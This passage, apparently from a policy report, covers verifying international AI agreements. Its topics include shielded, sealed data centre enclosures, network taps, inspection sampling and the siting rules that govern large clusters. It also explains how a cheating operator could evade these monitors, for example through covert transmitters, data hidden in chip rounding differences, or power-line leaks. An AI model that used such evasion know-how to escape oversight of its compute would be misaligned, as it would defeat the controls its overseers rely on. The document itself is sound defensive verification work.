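- Radio shielding must stop signals from leaving the zone, and separate power equipment must prevent anyone from learning about the computing from the power lines.
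- Windows are banned unless safety codes require them, in which case they must stay shut and block both radio and light.
- Every entrance must have two interlocking doors, with sensors to stop one person from following another through.
- At least two people with the highest internal clearance must be present at all times. They must escort everyone else and log what visitors do.

The computers that handle the most sensitive models also need shielded racks.

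These rules would also make a cluster much harder to monitor from outside, so a government that required SL5 security would need to let any verifier take measurements inside.

### When the owner is the suspect

A device ban can protect model weights from theft or stop the owner from adding undeclared chips and links. The equipment at the door may look the same for both purposes, but each requires a different person in charge of it.

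Under SL5, the company's chief security officer or site security manager accredits the Red Zones. This works against spies because the company wants to protect its model weights. It would not work if the company were secretly breaking an AI agreement, or helping a government to do so, because the same officer could approve a hidden transmitter as maintenance equipment, issue badges to the people installing it and delete the log entry.

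A verifier would therefore need a say over the list of approved devices and a presence at every entrance. The owner, in turn, has good reason to worry that the verifier's instruments could be used to steal the model. Missile inspections raised the same problem, and the START I treaty allowed the host country to examine inspectors' equipment before they used it. The rules for an AI cluster could require both sides to approve each device before it enters. SL5's rule that two people must always be present could also be adapted so that each side supplies one of them.

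Guards would have to check what enters and what leaves, because an owner could bring in chips to expand a cluster in secret and a thief could take out data containing the model weights. Declared chips could also be moved to an undeclared site. Scher and Thiergart propose that international inspectors count the chips in each data centre and install cameras, mainly to make sure that no chips leave. They think this is possible with existing technology if governments grant access.

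The checks would work much better against large numbers of chips than against covert links. A thousand extra GPUs would fill about 14 of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, which would be hard to get past a guarded loading bay. An optical fibre is less than a millimetre thick, and a small transmitter could arrive inside a legitimate replacement server. A large cluster needs a steady supply of spare parts, so guards could not treat every delivery as suspicious.

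Finding such a device later would take many inspections. If inspectors check n randomly chosen servers, and a fraction p of all the servers contain hidden hardware, the chance of finding at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

MIRI's formula for how many servers to inspect assumes that inspectors always recognise hidden hardware when they check a server that contains it. If 1% of a large cluster's servers had been altered, inspectors would need to check about 300 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 0.1% had been altered, they would need to check about 3,000. Examining parts as they arrive is easier, but it would miss hardware that was already inside when monitoring began, so the verifier would need to do a thorough search and take an inventory at the start.

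### Joint monitoring of entrances

The United States and the Soviet Union showed that rivals can share control of a factory's gate. From 1988, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, and watched its exits around the clock, first under a treaty on shorter-range missiles and then under START I, until that treaty expired in December 2009. Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same for several years at a rocket factory in Utah.

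The inspectors at Votkinsk had a simpler task than they would at a data centre. They were counting large missiles, so they could concentrate on vehicles big enough to carry one and did not have to search every worker's pockets or understand what happened inside the factory. The precedent therefore supports monitoring loading bays for racks of chips, but it is less useful for controlling phones, memory cards and small transmitters.

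MIRI proposes stricter controls for AI clusters. Guards from several countries would secure the perimeter, with motion sensors and cameras designed to reveal tampering, and everyone who entered would be monitored. Inspectors from different organisations would make unannounced visits and watch one another as well as the owner, so bribing one inspector would not be enough.

A site like Meta's, with five buildings, would need this protection at every door and loading bay, including emergency exits. The cameras could also expose commercial secrets, such as new hardware designs or the layout of the network. Pointing them at the entrances rather than the computers would reduce that risk, and they would still record most attempts to move equipment.

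MIRI expects monitoring to deter cheating partly because an owner who cheats has to avoid ever being caught, whereas a thief has to succeed only once. This deterrent depends on telling cheating apart from carelessness. If 1,000 people enter a site each day and one in 10,000 entries involves a forgotten phone, guards will find about three a month. Treating each one as a violation would soon damage the agreement's credibility, but ignoring them would give smugglers an easy excuse. Guards could record the incident and return a phone found at the door, with serious penalties reserved for devices that someone had altered or hidden inside the equipment.

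## Sealing a declared cluster so that its traffic can be checked

Gate checks and device bans cannot keep every hidden transmitter out of a cluster. A verifier can make any that get in nearly useless by sealing the hardware so that almost no data can leave except through cables the verifier monitors. This is the most developed use of emissions control for AI agreements, though nobody appears to have built a complete system.

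### What network taps can show

Network taps at the edge of an AI cluster copy data that includes users' prompts, the model's replies, files and engineers' commands. MIRI expects that automated checks of this traffic could confirm that the cluster runs only approved models, and that nobody is using them for banned purposes or training an unreported model. The checks could also confirm that a safety test ran on the declared model, not a substitute.

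Taps can work even if the verifier does not trust the AI chips, and engineers can add them to existing clusters. Security features built into the chips could reveal more than taps, but Harack and colleagues know of no way to image a modern chip's tens of billions of transistors without destroying it, or to prove that two chips are identical. If the security features had a flaw, the owners might have to replace the chips, which Baker and colleagues estimate would cost $120 billion for 4 million H100s.

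The tap that Cankaya and colleagues propose would handle outgoing data as follows:

1. A component called an active warden rewrites the parts of each data packet that could hide a message, such as arbitrary identification numbers. It then releases the packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries very little information.
2. A second processor calculates a hash of the packets' contents.
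3. The hash travels to the verifier along an optical fibre. A glass splitter sends an identical copy to the prover, who repeats the calculation to make sure the fibre carries only the correct hash.
4. The prover stores the original data. The verifier later picks hashes at random, and the prover must produce the data that matches them.
5. A secure computer repeats the work that supposedly produced the data and compares the results.

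Some of the numbers the warden inserts have to be unpredictable to protect the connection from hackers, but anyone who chose them alone could encode a message in them. Each side therefore commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two.

The verifier needs to check only a small sample. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random challenges would have a 96% chance of catching at least one, however much traffic the cluster handled. Storing the originals is a bigger task. In the worst case that Cankaya and colleagues consider, 200,000 GPUs each produce 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, with about 200 bytes of formatting per token. That makes about 7 million gigabytes a day before compression, though they expect storage to be a negligible part of a data centre's cost.

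In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya makes this tap part of a larger system that would do the checking inside the prover's own data centre, on at least three small clusters. The prover would trust one cluster, the verifier another and a third party the last. All three would receive the same data, and a result would leave the room only if they agreed on it. Harack and colleagues would instead do the checking at a jointly inspected data centre in neutral territory.

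All of this fails if data can bypass the taps. Radio waves, light, sound, wiring, cooling water and people can all carry information, and the tap's designers left it to others to block those paths. In May 2026, MIRI published a design for blocking them.

### A prover who cannot afford exposure

MIRI assumes that the prover is what cryptographers call a "covert adversary": it will exploit any weakness, but only if nobody is likely to notice, so it has to avoid detection every time it cheats.

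According to Cankaya's overview, cheating is deterred when the chance of detection, multiplied by what the cheater would lose if detected, exceeds what the cheater expects to gain. If a government would lose 20 times as much from exposure as it hoped to gain, any chance of detection above 5% would be enough to deter it. Small risks also add up, so a prover who runs a 5% risk every month has a 71% chance of exposure within two years.

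The verifier can therefore combine several defences that would each be too weak alone. It can also keep the exact sensitivity of its sensors secret, so the prover doesn't know how faint a hidden signal would need to be to go undetected.

However, a prover could build a copy of the monitored cluster, practise cheating on it in private and then use only the methods that worked reliably. Deterrence also requires the verifier to recognise cheating. A failed check might result from a violation, a hardware fault or a mistake in the checking software, and a prover who can plausibly blame a malfunction has less to fear. Cankaya proposes testing the system to learn what ordinary errors look like, and agreeing in advance on a series of investigations that would end in a finding of either error or malice. None of this would deter a government that had decided to leave the agreement and no longer cared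 about exposure.

### How much data could still get out

Blocking every possible signal would be very expensive, so MIRI would tolerate a leak of a few kilobits per second. The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the maximum rate at which a signal can carry data:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the width of the frequency band in hertz, and S/N is the signal power divided by the noise power. If the signal is as strong as the noise, a band 1 GHz wide can carry a billion bits per second.

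To hold that band to 1,000 bits per second, the verifier must keep log₂(1 + S/N) at or below one millionth. This limits S/N to about 0.0000007, so the signal has to be about 62 dB weaker than the noise. For a limit of 5,000 bits per second, about 55 dB is enough. At such low ratios, capacity is almost exactly proportional to S/N, so weakening the signal by another 10 dB cuts capacity by a factor of ten. Spreading the same weak signal over a wider band barely helps the prover, because the receiver then picks up more noise too.

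The verifier can reach 62 dB by weakening the signal, adding noise, and using sensors that force the prover to transmit faintly. If the strongest transmitter that the sensors would miss is as powerful as the verifier's noise, metal walls would have to provide the full 62 dB. If the noise were 20 dB stronger than that transmitter, 42 dB of shielding would be enough. MIRI notes that some commercial enclosures already achieve 100 dB between 100 MHz and 10 GHz, but they do not have to let in the air, power and cables that AI racks need.

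Shielding and noise reinforce each other only if the signal and the noise reach the receiver by different routes. When the noise source and the transmitter are in the same box, the wall weakens the signal and the noise equally, so their ratio stays the same. MIRI's formula multiplies the effects of shielding and noise, which makes sense for a receiver in the next rack with noise aimed directly at it. For a receiver outside the box, the verifier should rely on either the noise or the shielding, whichever has the larger effect, or add another source of noise outside.

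At 5 kilobits per second, the time needed to move data depends heavily on its size.

| Data | Size | Time at 5 kilobits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Page of text | 3 kilobytes | 5 seconds |
| Long document | 1 megabyte | 27 minutes |
| Small file | 100 megabytes | About 2 days |
| Model with 70 billion parameters, at one byte each | 70 gigabytes | Over 3 years |
| Very large model | 1 terabyte | About 50 years |

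This limit would stop a prover from secretly moving a large model into or out of a cluster. It would also prevent the cluster from joining an ordinary training run elsewhere, since the sites would need to exchange far more data than the limit allows to stay synchronized.

The link could still let out the results of secret work. With a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, each token takes at most about 17 bits, so the link could carry nearly 300 tokens a second, much faster than anyone can read. If a cluster secretly found a flaw in another country's computer systems, it could send out a description in seconds. Cankaya and colleagues consider hidden computing combined with a slow leak of results to be the main remaining risk, and they conclude that verifiers would also need to check how the chips spend their time.

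The total leak also grows with the number of sealed units. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would fill about 174 of the eight-rack units in MIRI's example. If each leaked 5 kilobits per second, together they could move the 70-billion-parameter model in about a week. But to move data that fast, the prover would need hidden hardware in every unit, so inspectors would have a chance of finding some in any unit they opened. Limiting each unit's leak therefore makes inspections more effective.

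### An enclosure for eight racks

MIRI's example encloses eight racks of Nvidia's GB300 system, which hold 576 GPUs. A sheet-metal box covers at least five sides, and more metal separates the racks from each other. Cables, pipes and air enter through channels with at least two right-angle bends, which weaken radio waves and sound. The box uses about 68 square metres of steel one millimetre thick, weighing about half a tonne. The raw steel costs only $310 to $445, so most of the cost is in making the enclosure.

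Inside the metal box, a transmitter controlled by the verifier aims radio noise at the racks. The noise has to be unpredictable, or the prover could subtract it from a recording. The verifier knows the pattern and can subtract it. Ordinary radio equipment has cancelled known noise by 39 dB, a factor of about 8,000, so the verifier's antenna could pick up signals that the noise would hide from anyone else. The verifier could also switch off the noise briefly at unpredictable times and listen. The box keeps the noise from interfering with other people's radios.

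Power cables are harder to protect. Their filters must pass mains power, which alternates 50 or 60 times a second, with very little loss. Commercial filters built to government security standards typically also let through signals at a few kilohertz. Each eight-rack unit has 64 power cables. If each cable passed a 10-kilohertz band, with the signal as strong as the noise, together they could carry 640 kilobits per second. MIRI would add noise to each cable to reduce its capacity to tens of bits per second. Even at 50 bits per second each, the 64 cables would use 3.2 kilobits per second of the allowance.

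Many of the other defences are mechanical:

- Gaps between the racks and soft mounts beneath them stop vibrations from spreading.
- Cooling water falls through the air into a transparent tank, which interrupts the column of water and makes it hard to hide a cable in the pipes.
- A plate of tempered glass under each rack shatters if anyone drills up through the floor.

MIRI does not try to block heat or slowly changing magnetic fields, because their low frequencies limit how much data they can carry.

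The authorised optical fibres also need protection, because their light could carry more than the declared data. The verifier can convert the incoming light into an electrical signal at the boundary and use that signal to generate new light on the other side. A unit that only serves users would need a handful of converters, at hundreds of dollars each, while one used for large-scale training would need hundreds. MIRI expects the converters for a training unit to cost a few per cent of what the servers do, which would be more than its estimate for the whole basic enclosure.

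### Inspecting for altered hardware

Inspectors can run some checks without interrupting the work, such as turning on a noise source inside the enclosure and measuring how much noise gets out. Opening a server takes longer and requires some downtime, but it can expose undeclared drives or transmitters. Inspectors can also X-ray components and compare them with known good ones, or take them apart in a laboratory. To reveal tampering, manufacturers could set the verifier's filters and sensors in clear resin with reflective particles, and inspectors would record the pattern of the particles.

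The formula for random checks of servers, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, also applies to sealed units. If 5% of units have been altered, ten checks have a 40% chance of finding at least one, and 45 checks have a 90% chance. The size of the cluster hardly affects these odds, so 45 checks would work about as well even at Meta's site, which has roughly 2,300 racks. Ten new random checks every month would have a 99.8% chance of finding an altered unit within a year, provided the prover left the alterations in place.

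These figures hold only if every check is perfect. If inspectors noticed only half of the altered units they examined, ten checks would have a 22% chance of success, and reaching 90% would take 91 checks. MIRI is unsure whether inspectors could find the best-hidden hardware. It suspects that a capable intelligence service could, especially if inspectors could take components away and study them without a time limit.

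Random checks are also unlikely to catch a single alteration. If the prover altered one rack at Meta's site, 45 checks would miss it 98% of the time. Harack and colleagues warn that inspecting finished chips cannot guard against a threat that needs only one altered component. In that case, the enclosure is the main defence because it limits how much the component can send.

### Costs and evidence

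MIRI estimates that the materials for each eight-rack unit would cost $35,000 to $150,000. At $4 million per rack, that is 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks. The range is wide largely because manufacturers now make suitable power filters to order, mostly by hand, and MIRI found it hard to estimate their cost in mass production.

The enclosures for the cluster of 100,000 GPUs would cost between $6 million and $26 million, excluding guards and inspections, which could easily cost more. Destroying ten racks in a single inspection would cost $40 million, more than all the enclosures. Inspectors would probably reserve destructive inspection for cheaper components that make good hiding places, as MIRI suggests.

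The design comes from a three-week study that built no prototype. MIRI calls its cost estimate a work in progress and expects governments to want a prototype, tested by a team trying to defeat it, before they trust the design. Many of the parts already exist, but making them work together around a running cluster is a separate problem. The CHIME telescope in Canada runs its GPUs behind heavy shielding, but its operators want the shielding to work, whereas a prover might try to get around it.

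Much of the supporting research also comes from Cankaya, who wrote the enclosure study and the system overview and was lead author of the tap design. Agreement among the three should therefore not count as independent confirmation. There are signs of wider interest. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, also by Cankaya, reports that about 40 people attended a workshop on AI verification in Berkeley, California, and mostly agreed on a first system to build. It would add monitoring devices to existing data centres and use a separate, restricted cluster for checking. Several participants wanted to build small demonstrations from off-the-shelf parts, but the field was still tiny and short of money and skilled people.

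Cankaya's overview calls for the whole verification system to cost less than 10% as much as the monitored hardware, ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to install. The enclosure estimate is below the 1% target, but that target also has to cover the taps, checking clusters and staff. If an agreement had to take effect quickly, MIRI would start with radio shielding and power filters and add the other defences later.

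### Sealing racks, pods or buildings

The smaller the sealed unit, the less computing can take place without passing data through a tap. But smaller units need more walls, filters and taps, and the taps have to handle much more traffic.

| Sealed unit | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Rack | Limits unmonitored work to a few dozen GPUs | Needs the most equipment, and taps on very fast links |
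| Pod or group of racks | Can hold everything needed to run a large model for users | Inspectors must supervise frequent repairs |
| Building | Has relatively few outside cables to tap | Thousands of GPUs can work together unobserved |

For inference, a pod or small group of racks is a natural unit to enclose because very little data needs to cross the boundary. On the tap design's assumptions, 576 GPUs would send out about 1.8 gigabits per second. The back-end network at Meta's site can carry about 250,000 times as much for the same number of GPUs. But operators often use one pod to process prompts and another to generate the replies, with heavy traffic between them, so an enclosure might have to include both.

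Training is harder because many pods must constantly exchange results. The verifier can either tap these fast connections or put the entire training cluster inside one boundary. Baker and colleagues estimate that each server tap would have to handle around 100 gigabytes per second. That would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so the taps would have to process the data immediately or record random samples. Links between individual chips would be even harder to tap because they can carry ten times as much data and their designs are often secret.

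A single boundary around a building would also miss smaller training runs inside it. MIRI warns that a cheater could train with much less communication between pods, with a moderate loss of performance. Scher and Thiergart raise a similar concern about combining small clusters in different places. Sealing each pod would help with both problems, since a few kilobits per second is probably too little even for training methods designed to use less communication.

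Harack and colleagues suggest using several boundaries, with monitored pods inside a monitored building, so that most traffic would leave more than one record. They also suggest keeping pods at least a few feet from other equipment to make close-range leaks harder.

Maintenance could be the biggest practical problem with sealed pods. Cankaya and colleagues use a failure rate of about one per 50,000 GPU-hours, based on Meta's training of one of its models. At that rate, each eight-rack unit would have a failure every three or four days, and the cluster of 100,000 GPUs about 48 a day. If inspectors had to watch every repair, they would need a large permanent staff. Operators could instead install spare chips, switch off the broken ones and repair them in batches, with inspectors present.

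For military clusters, Harack and colleagues propose sealing the hardware in a standard shipping container. Inspectors would examine the contents, and the owner could then move the container to a secret location while sensors reported any tampering. The owner would have to either bring the container back for repairs or accept declining performance as chips failed.

### Leaks through the monitored cables

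Even perfect walls would not stop a prover from hiding data in the cluster's permitted traffic. AI chips can produce slightly different results depending on the order in which they add numbers, so repeating a calculation may not give exactly the same answer. If the checker tolerates small differences, a prover could use them to carry information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a prover could hide about 0.1 bits per token this way.

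For 200,000 GPUs running at full speed, that amounts to 40 megabits per second, or 8,000 times the 5 kilobits per second in MIRI's example. At that rate, the prover could send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case that assumes the prover controls every reply, but it means that sealing the cluster more tightly would achieve little until the traffic checks become more precise.

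The best remedy is to make each calculation exactly repeatable. The prover would record the type of chip, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips and how many requests it processed together. The verifier could then repeat the additions in the same order. Cankaya has demonstrated this in software with a 4-billion-parameter model. Cankaya and colleagues also point to software released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2026, which makes a much larger model's calculations repeatable, reportedly with little loss of speed. If this works across a whole cluster, the leak could shrink to almost nothing.

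Other leaks through the tap are much smaller. By the same estimate, a prover who faked hardware failures could send out only about one kilobit a day. The design does not limit data hidden in incoming traffic, because users' prompts and files vary too much to check in the same way.

A tap on an encrypted connection records only scrambled data. Baker and colleagues say the prover would therefore have to leave the traffic unencrypted or share the keys, which could weaken the cluster's security. For this reason, the Berkeley workshop identified a possible conflict with the demanding SL5 security standard. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that the prover could store the keys and release them to the checking computers only after each session ends.

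### Combining the seal with other checks

Harack and colleagues think a complete seal is much harder to achieve than it first appears. Inspectors would have to rule out every form of electromagnetic and acoustic signal, as well as leaks by staff, and transmitters keep getting smaller. MIRI would tolerate a small leak, but that only works if other checks can deal with whatever gets through. Harack and colleagues also advise against relying on a monitored boundary alone.

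Accounting for the chips' time would also help. If declared work explains everything the chips have done, they had little time left to produce secret results that could leak. Baker and colleagues propose checking this with power meters and other sensors, and by rerunning samples of the declared work. These methods are imprecise, so small amounts of hidden computing could escape notice. Taps could provide better evidence, but nobody yet knows how to analyse the recorded traffic well enough to prove that a cluster ran only the declared program.

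Another option is to erase the cluster's memory regularly, so that nobody could slowly assemble a hidden model there over a weak connection. The verifier would fill the memory with random data and then request pieces of it at unpredictable times. A machine that had kept something else in that space could not return them quickly. Cankaya estimates that the process would take tens of minutes for a pod's main memory and hours for its storage drives.

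The checking room would need a much tighter seal than the cluster itself. The verifier's own programmable computers would handle the prover's secrets there, so even a few leaked bits could matter. But the room might hold as few as three racks, and guarding those extremely carefully is more realistic than guarding an entire data centre that way.

If a cluster proves too difficult to seal, its owner can switch it off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as the fallback for any declared hardware that a verifier cannot monitor with confidence. The owner would lose any useful work the cluster was doing, but inspectors would only need to confirm that the chips had no power, which they could do without taps or a limit on leaks.

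## Zones that keep large facilities out or confine them to named places

American towns and counties already decide where many data centres may go, to protect residents from noise, exhaust fumes and the loss of farmland. A developer refused in one county can usually apply in another, so local rules have had more effect on where and when companies build than on how much computing capacity they end up with.

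### Setbacks, zoning and moratoria

A setback is a minimum distance between a building and something else, often a home. The AI Now Institute considers Tempe, Arizona, to have the strongest such rule for data centres, at 500 feet from residential property. The institute itself recommends half a mile, which is about five times the distance but excludes about 28 times the area. Around a single isolated house, that is about 500 acres instead of 18. The longer setback might leave no legal site in a suburb but would leave plenty in a county of scattered farms, so a strict setback mostly pushes large clusters into the countryside.

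Zoning rules sort land by its permitted uses. Prince William County, Virginia, bars data centres from agricultural districts, and Atlanta bars them from districts that mix industry with other uses. Many other places approve data centres "by right", meaning a project can go ahead without special review if it meets the general criteria.

A facility in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has about 200 data centres, shows how much can change after such an approval. *One obstacle for Trump's AI power pledge* (Wittenberg, 2026) describes the site, which Vantage Data Centers owns in Sterling. The plans showed gas turbines as a temporary power source, which the zoning rules seemed to allow. The electricity company then told Vantage that it would have to wait three years for a grid connection, so Vantage ran the whole site on eight turbines, which people can hear half a mile away.

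County officials realised this only when one of them toured the working facility. Michael Turner, vice chair of the county board, said "There are no zoning rules to cover this". The county is now drafting noise rules for data centres and stricter rules for turbines that supply all of a site's power. A siting rule for AI would have the same weakness if officials checked only the building plans, because an operator can fill an approved hall with faster chips without changing the building.

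Some local governments have refused projects outright. In spring 2025, Pittsylvania County, Virginia, voted down a campus that would have had its own 3,500 MW gas plant. In September 2025, the township board in Saline, Michigan, voted four to one against rezoning 575 acres of farmland for a data centre. The developer sued immediately, and AI Now Institute reports that a settlement let the project use 250 acres in return for $14 million towards farmland, community projects and fire services. The refusal kept more than half the land out of the project, though the smaller site won't necessarily hold fewer chips.

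Penalties can also be too small to deter a company spending billions. Benton County, Arkansas, for example, fines violators of its data centre ordinance $1,000.

Power Magazine's *Contested 5-GW Ridgeline Gas, Solar, and Data-Center Complex in West Virginia Clears* cites a tally by ElectricChoice.com, an electricity marketplace, of at least 225 data centre moratoria or restrictions across 30 states. The same tally, reported in August 2026, lists 61 major projects announced or under construction, more than a dozen of them at or above 1 GW. The United States has more than 3,000 counties, so most of the country remains open. The count of restrictions combines different kinds and does not estimate how much computing they prevented. If refusals spread to most places with enough land and power, the delays could together limit growth, but nobody would have chosen that limit or be able to adjust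 it easily.

Air permits come closer to limiting computing, since a site without a grid connection can run only as many chips as its generators can power. But operators can apply to run more generators. A satellite image from October 2025 showed 12 gas turbines at xAI's site in Memphis. By August 2026, about 60 turbines powered the company's data centre there, according to *What Are Data Centers?*, West Virginia Public Broadcasting's online collection of its reports.

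### The Tucker County case

Fundamental Data, a private company from Virginia, plans to build the Ridgeline data centre complex inside a radio-quiet zone, near the small towns of Davis and Thomas in Tucker County, West Virginia. According to Power Magazine, the first phase would have about 800 MW of gas turbines, nearly 1.3 GW of solar panels and 14 data centre buildings that would use more than 2 GW. A second phase would add 3.1 GW of gas power. The company hopes to begin operating in 2028.

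The initial site covers 291 acres, but NPR's *Plans for a data center threaten scenic wilderness and dark skies* (2026) cites local reports that the complex could grow to 10,000 acres. A company official said only that it would cover "thousands of acres" if fully developed.

The West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection's *Final Determination* lists the power plant's coordinates as 39.154° north and 79.466° west. This location is inside the National Radio Quiet Zone, about 86 km from the Green Bank Telescope. It is about 11 km south of the zone's northern edge, which NRAO gives as 39.250° north, and well within the eastern and western edges. Few of the rules that apply in the zone have much to do with computing.

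| Rule | Does it reach the site? | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| National Radio Quiet Zone | Yes | Fixed, licensed transmitters, such as a microwave link on the roof |
| West Virginia's ten-mile radio law | No, the telescope is 54 miles away | Nothing at this distance |
| Federal limits on stray radio noise | Yes | Each device separately, with no total for the site |
| State air permit | Yes | Fuel, operating hours and pollution from the turbines |
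| Local zoning | No, the state has overridden local control | Nothing |

The servers' radio noise would probably not harm the telescope. Under the earlier example's assumptions, noise from 10,000 servers would exceed the interference threshold by about 28 dB at 86 km if nothing stood in the way. At the density of Meta's site, 2 GW of computing would fill about 30,000 racks, which would raise the excess to about 33 dB if each rack counts as one device. But mountains lie between Ridgeline and Green Bank, and at Penticton even small hills weakened signals by more than 50 dB at 408 MHz. The quiet zone's rules don't require anyone to confirm this with measurements.

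The fight over Ridgeline has instead centred on the air permit. Local officials first heard of the project in March 2025, after an environmentalist spotted a legal notice in a newspaper, according to Brookings' *Will a data center be good for Thomas and Davis* (2025). The state received 1,605 written comments, most of them opposed, and issued the permit in August 2025.

The West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection's *Response to Public Comments* (2025) explains that the department could consider only air quality. It had no authority over noise, light, water or tourism, or over how anyone used the electricity. The application covered the power supply for one of the country's largest computing sites but not the data centre itself, and the department said that servers would not need an air permit anyway because they "produce no air emissions".

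The permit still limits how much computing the turbines can support. NPR puts the first plant at about 785 MW. If all of that power went to a cluster like Meta's, the cluster could run roughly 430,000 GPUs. The company could run more by adding solar power, connecting to the grid or getting a permit for the second gas plant, so the permit caps one source of power, not the site's total.

The department also let the company keep details of the turbines secret. The public permit sets combined limits on fuel, operating hours and pollution instead of giving figures for each turbine. An AI agreement could similarly have operators publish a site's total computing power and show the details of its chips only to inspectors. But opponents of Ridgeline argue that the redactions kept them from checking the permit properly, so a total is useful only if someone trustworthy can see the figures behind it.

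Opponents appealed to the state's Air Quality Board, which upheld the permit on 5 February 2026 with one small change to the testing requirements. On 26 August, the Intermediate Court of Appeals dismissed two further challenges for procedural reasons, according to Schulz (2026) in *Community, Conservation Groups Ask Courts To Properly Review Challenges To Data Center*. Howes (2026) says in the opponents' press release, *Groups seek a hearing after procedural dismissals in Fundamental Data permit appeals*, that the court decided the main appeal belonged before the state Supreme Court. The opponents had also tried to file there, but the Supreme Court had not accepted the filing. They planned to ask it to decide which court should hear the case.

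In July 2026, the same groups questioned whether the company had controlled the land when it received its air permit. The state examined a redacted purchase agreement and concluded on 13 August that the company had. The air permit was still the project's only regulatory approval then.

Stargazers object to the project's light, which the radio-quiet zone does not cover. An analysis by the Northern Virginia Astronomy Club, cited by NPR, found that the first phase could increase sky glow near Blackwater Falls State Park by 528%. The park is seeking official recognition for its dark skies. The company promises well-designed lighting but says that safety comes first.

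### A state that overrode local control

West Virginia's governor signed House Bill 2014 in April 2025, weeks after the Ridgeline application became public. The law created special districts where large data centres can have their own power supply, and it overrode local control over them. A district can cover up to 2,250 acres, and a data centre counts as "high-impact" if it needs at least 90 MW, according to Mountain Media News. At the same number of GPUs per megawatt as Meta's site, 90 MW would support about 50,000 GPUs.

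These districts are siting zones designed to attract clusters. Fundamental Data told a US senator that it chose Tucker County partly because the county lacked the local zoning and permitting that add cost and time elsewhere. Strict rules in other counties make those without them more valuable to developers, so uneven local restrictions can concentrate clusters where oversight is weakest.

McGovern, who opposes the project, writes in *The fight against Fundamental Data continues* that the Speaker of the state's House of Delegates led the law's passage and now represents Fundamental Data in court. The project's opponents consider this a conflict of interest.

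Other projects in West Virginia have moved forward during the dispute over the Tucker County project. West Virginia Public Broadcasting reports that the Monarch campus in Mason County is expected to generate 8 GW when complete, and that Anthropic has agreed to spend $45 billion over six years on computing there. Google has bought land for a data centre in Putnam County. Even if opponents defeat Ridgeline, these other projects will probably add far more computing power to the state than it would lose.

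### A shared vibration budget in Scotland

The Eskdalemuir seismic array in southern Scotland is the closest precedent for a siting zone that protects a treaty verifier's instruments. Its buried sensors belong to the international network that detects nuclear tests. Turning wind turbines shake the ground slightly at a few cycles per second, and seismologists use the same frequencies to detect distant explosions.

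After researchers at Keele University measured vibrations from wind turbines in 2005, Britain's Ministry of Defence decided to oppose any turbine within 10 km of the array. The combined vibration from turbines between 10 and 50 km away could not exceed 0.336 nanometres at the array, about the size of an atom.

Vibrations from separate turbines are not synchronised, so their sizes don't simply add up. The total is

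A = √(a₁² + a₂² + a₃² + …)

where each a is the vibration from one turbine by the time it reaches the array. Suppose a turbine far from the array contributes 0.01 nanometres. About 1,100 of them would fill the budget. If a turbine closer to the array contributes 0.05 nanometres, only 45 would fill it, because five times the vibration uses 25 times as much of the budget.

The Scottish rule is stronger than Green Bank's in one respect, because it limits the total from all the turbines instead of checking each one separately.

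Deciding who gets to use the budget has been difficult. The ministry allocated it to wind farms in the order they applied, and none was left within a few years. The ministry then had to object to new wind farms, even though some of those with a share had not been built and might never be. A few turbines just outside the 10 km circle could also use as much of the budget as a much larger wind farm farther away.

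Better measurements, published in 2014, showed that the original model had overestimated the vibration. This made room for more turbines, but developers soon claimed that capacity too. The Scottish government and the wind industry have since worked with the ministry on a limit for each wind farm that takes account of how much power it generates. Such a limit would favour sites farther away and turbines that vibrate less, so wind farms could generate more electricity within the same vibration budget.

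An AI agreement could set a shared budget for computing power in a region, or for the number of chips across several countries. The Eskdalemuir case suggests that shares should expire if nobody builds the facility, and that the agreement should set the allocation method before the budget fills up. It also shows that basing a limit on measurements is useful, provided officials can update the model without renegotiating the whole agreement.

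A zone that only protected sensors would be less useful for AI. Seismologists at Eskdalemuir can detect explosions thousands of kilometres away, so one quiet site helps monitor much of the world. But the vibration and radio noise from a cluster are hard to identify beyond its immediate surroundings, so a verifier would first have to know where the suspected buildings were, and then need a separate quiet zone around each one.

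### Confining AI chips to registered sites

A stricter siting rule would ban large groups of AI chips everywhere except at registered, monitored sites. MIRI's draft agreement does this but exempts groups of chips no more powerful than 16 H100s. It would limit AI work mainly through conditions at the sites, but an agreement could also cap their size and number.

Relatively few sites would be needed. Four million H100s draw about 4 GW, so they would fit into four sites as large as the Anthropic-Amazon facility at New Carlisle, or about 27 the size of Meta's. Governments could register the largest existing data centres and bring in chips only from smaller ones. The chips would be easy to transport, since two ordinary servers hold 16 H100s, but the receiving site would need enough spare power and cooling.

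If every site had the same power limit, the total computing allowed would be

C = n × P × e

where n is the number of sites, P is the power limit for each and e is the computing that chips can do per unit of power. Better chips raise e without breaking the rule. Replacing H100s with the newer Nvidia hardware that Parshall considers about twice as efficient could double the computing at every site while its power use stayed the same. An agreement would have to lower P regularly or limit computing directly, which would require inspectors to know which chips were installed.

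Arms control offers a precedent for limiting both the location and the size of facilities. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two missile defence areas each. Each area could have a radius of up to 150 km and hold up to 100 launchers. In 1974, they agreed to reduce this to one area each.

The treaty also allowed each country to put new early-warning radars only along its borders, facing outward. In 1983, American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space, a use the treaty allowed anywhere. It did not admit until 1989 that the radar violated the treaty.

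Satellites quickly found a building in the wrong place, but an exemption based on its purpose kept the dispute going for six years. An AI agreement that confined only training clusters would be open to the same dispute, because an owner could claim that an unregistered building was for inference or weather forecasting. A rule that covered every large group of AI chips, whatever their use, would be easier to enforce, but it would also cover hospitals, universities and companies doing work that poses no danger.

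Concentrating chips would also create new risks. A few sites are easier to guard than many, but an attack on one could destroy a large share of the world's computing power. A government that hosted a site could expel the inspectors and seize the chips. Countries without a site would depend on others for computing power and might reject the agreement unless it guaranteed them a share.

### Special compute zones

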